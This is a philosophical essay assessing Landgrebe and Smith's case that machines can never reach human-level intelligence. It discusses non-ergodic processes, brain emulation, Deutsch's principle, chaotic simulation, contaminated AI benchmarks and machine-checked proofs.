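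Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think that Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI but relied on the wrong kind of argument. They want to replace his philosophy with mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book first published in 2022, set out their case against what they call artificial general intelligence. In outline:

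1. Human-level AI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

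Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who hold that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics. They define a complex system as one whose parts affect one another, whose behaviour depends on its surroundings, and whose range of possible states keeps changing. People can model parts of such a system roughly and for limited purposes, as weather forecasters do. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody will ever model one well enough to reproduce it, and they compare this hope to that of building a perpetual motion machine. They don't think anyone can build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow either.

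If every step is sound, the argument rules out all three routes. Steps 3 to 5 alone would rule out only copying, so the case against theory and training depends on step 2.

### A gamble that is good on average

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 9, 2026) gives the mathematical idea behind step 4. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, throwing one die a million times gives about the same average as a million people each throwing a die once.

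Their example of a process that is not ergodic comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the expected gain is 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount. The typical growth factor per round is therefore the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of roughly 5%.

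The table follows players who start with $100.

| Rounds | Average over all players | A player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36, so three players in four have lost money. A few extremely lucky players pull the average up, while almost everyone else's money approaches zero.

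Landgrebe and Smith connect this to how machines learn. Training reduces a system's average error on past examples, and the usual mathematical guarantees of future performance apply only if future examples come from the same source with the same probabilities. They argue that people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that no collection of past examples covers, so excellent test scores don't guarantee that a system will continue to do well.

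That is correct, but lacking a guarantee of success does not make failure certain. The gamble also shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. A few lines of code can simulate it, and the table gives its exact averages. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are much harder to model than this example. If so, the obstacle is whatever makes those systems harder, and Landgrebe and Smith still need to show that no learning method can overcome it.

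### Whether a machine has to model a brain

Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. A cash register matches a person at addition without modelling the person, and a chess program can beat a champion without predicting the champion's next move. Human-level AI has to find a good diagnosis or write a sensible contract, but it can do so without predicting which words a particular doctor or lawyer would use. Landgrebe and Smith say in the book that they have considered and rejected other ways to build a general intelligence, so they would regard these examples as too narrow.

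They put more weight on conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that any such machine must be able to talk with people about an open-ended range of subjects, without requiring extra effort from them. They named three "insurmountable hurdles" to this:

- Human dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model.
- It varies so much that nobody could collect enough examples for training.
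- Much of what people mean is left unsaid, and a machine cannot recover it from the words alone.

Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that nothing close to human dialogue had yet been achieved. Language models have since learned from ordinary text to talk about almost anything, using the kind of method that Landgrebe and Smith had ruled out. In the 15-minute Turing tests, interrogators often took a model for the human. This does not prove that models can handle every conversation, and Landgrebe and Smith never accepted Turing's test as a sufficient standard. But the results show that models can converse convincingly despite the hurdles that were supposed to prevent it.

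The argument from a changing world also risks ruling out human intelligence. Human brains learned from the past too, through evolution and individual experience, and they face the same unpredictable future. Landgrebe and Smith say that a brain can nevertheless respond well to such a future "without any preparation", and call this ability intelligence. So at least one physical system can cope without a mathematical guarantee. They would answer that the brain is itself a complex system, while a computer can only run mathematical models. The question then is whether a computer could reproduce what the brain physically does.

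### Deutsch's principle

David Deutsch's version of the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, from 1985, was that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because ordinary computers cannot do this in the strict sense he intended. Landgrebe and Smith call his version the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

The argument for simulating a brain starts from the premise that the brain is a finite physical system. According to quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time *t* according to

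$$U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}$$

where *U*(*t*) turns the system's starting state into its later state, *H* represents its energy, *i* is the square root of −1 and ħ is a constant of nature. If Deutsch's principle is true, a quantum computer can follow this change as accurately as anyone likes.

Landgrebe and Smith make three replies. First, the principle is an unproved conjecture, and they think present-day physics does not support it. Second, the simulation would need *H*, the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, and a description of everything around them. Nobody can measure all this. Third, a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible course of events. It could not predict the open world the brain has to deal with.

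The first reply is fair. The second is a good argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but few people plan to do that. Most plans for brain emulation work at a much coarser level than individual molecules, as the fairly successful fruit fly model did. The poor state of worm models is still a reason for caution.

The third reply seems mistaken. A simulated brain connected to a camera and a microphone could respond to events as they happened, as a person does, without having to predict them all in advance. A human life is also a single course of events, and a machine that could live one with ordinary human competence would be as intelligent as a person.

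*Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (Highfield, 2026) raises a related doubt about whether digital computers can reproduce whatever a brain does. A simple example of the difficulty is a calculation that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. With exact arithmetic, almost every starting number produces a sequence that never settles into a repeating pattern. A computer that stores only 50 binary digits loses one at each doubling, so after 50 steps it reaches 0 and stays there.

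This is a real failure, because the computer gets the general pattern wrong as well as the details. But a programmer can fix it by adding a random digit to the end of the number after every step, which makes the number wander as it should. It will not follow the original number's path, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not require a copied brain to follow its original exactly either.

In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain the right equations and starting conditions for computing a complex system's behaviour. They say they do not claim that the behaviour would be uncomputable for someone who had them. Their position is therefore weaker than Penrose's, because it allows that a program for human-level intelligence might exist. Training can find programs that nobody knows how to write, so they have to show that it will never find this one.

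### Contaminated tests and checked proofs

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI's high scores on benchmark tests, which many people would cite against them, are unreliable. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best models scored around 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

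Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out as a replacement with problems they were less likely to have seen. Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks were also longer and harder, so memorised answers do not explain the whole drop. On some multiple-choice tests, models could even guess incorrect answer options that researchers had hidden, which suggests they had seen the questions before. Chatbot rankings based on people's preferences have a different problem, because some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best score.

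These are good reasons to distrust a benchmark score on its own. But some of the flawed software problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which made the models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that bad tests do not show that machines lack the ability, let alone that they can never have it.

These criticisms mostly don't apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced six weeks after their paper. No published proof existed for a model to memorise. Length and a confident style make no difference to Lean, which rejects a proof if a single step fails. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, but this is far easier than reading the proof. De Toffoli and Duede list further AI results from 2026, including solutions to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and to hundreds of other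 open questions. A lucky guess or a leaked answer could not account for all of these.

Landgrebe and Smith can still reply that mathematics, like Go, has fixed rules, while people live in a world that keeps changing. Checked proofs do not show that a machine could run a school or calm a frightened patient. To test such abilities, the paper proposes using constantly renewed material that developers have not seen and cannot train for. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail these tests, and researchers can check that prediction by running them.
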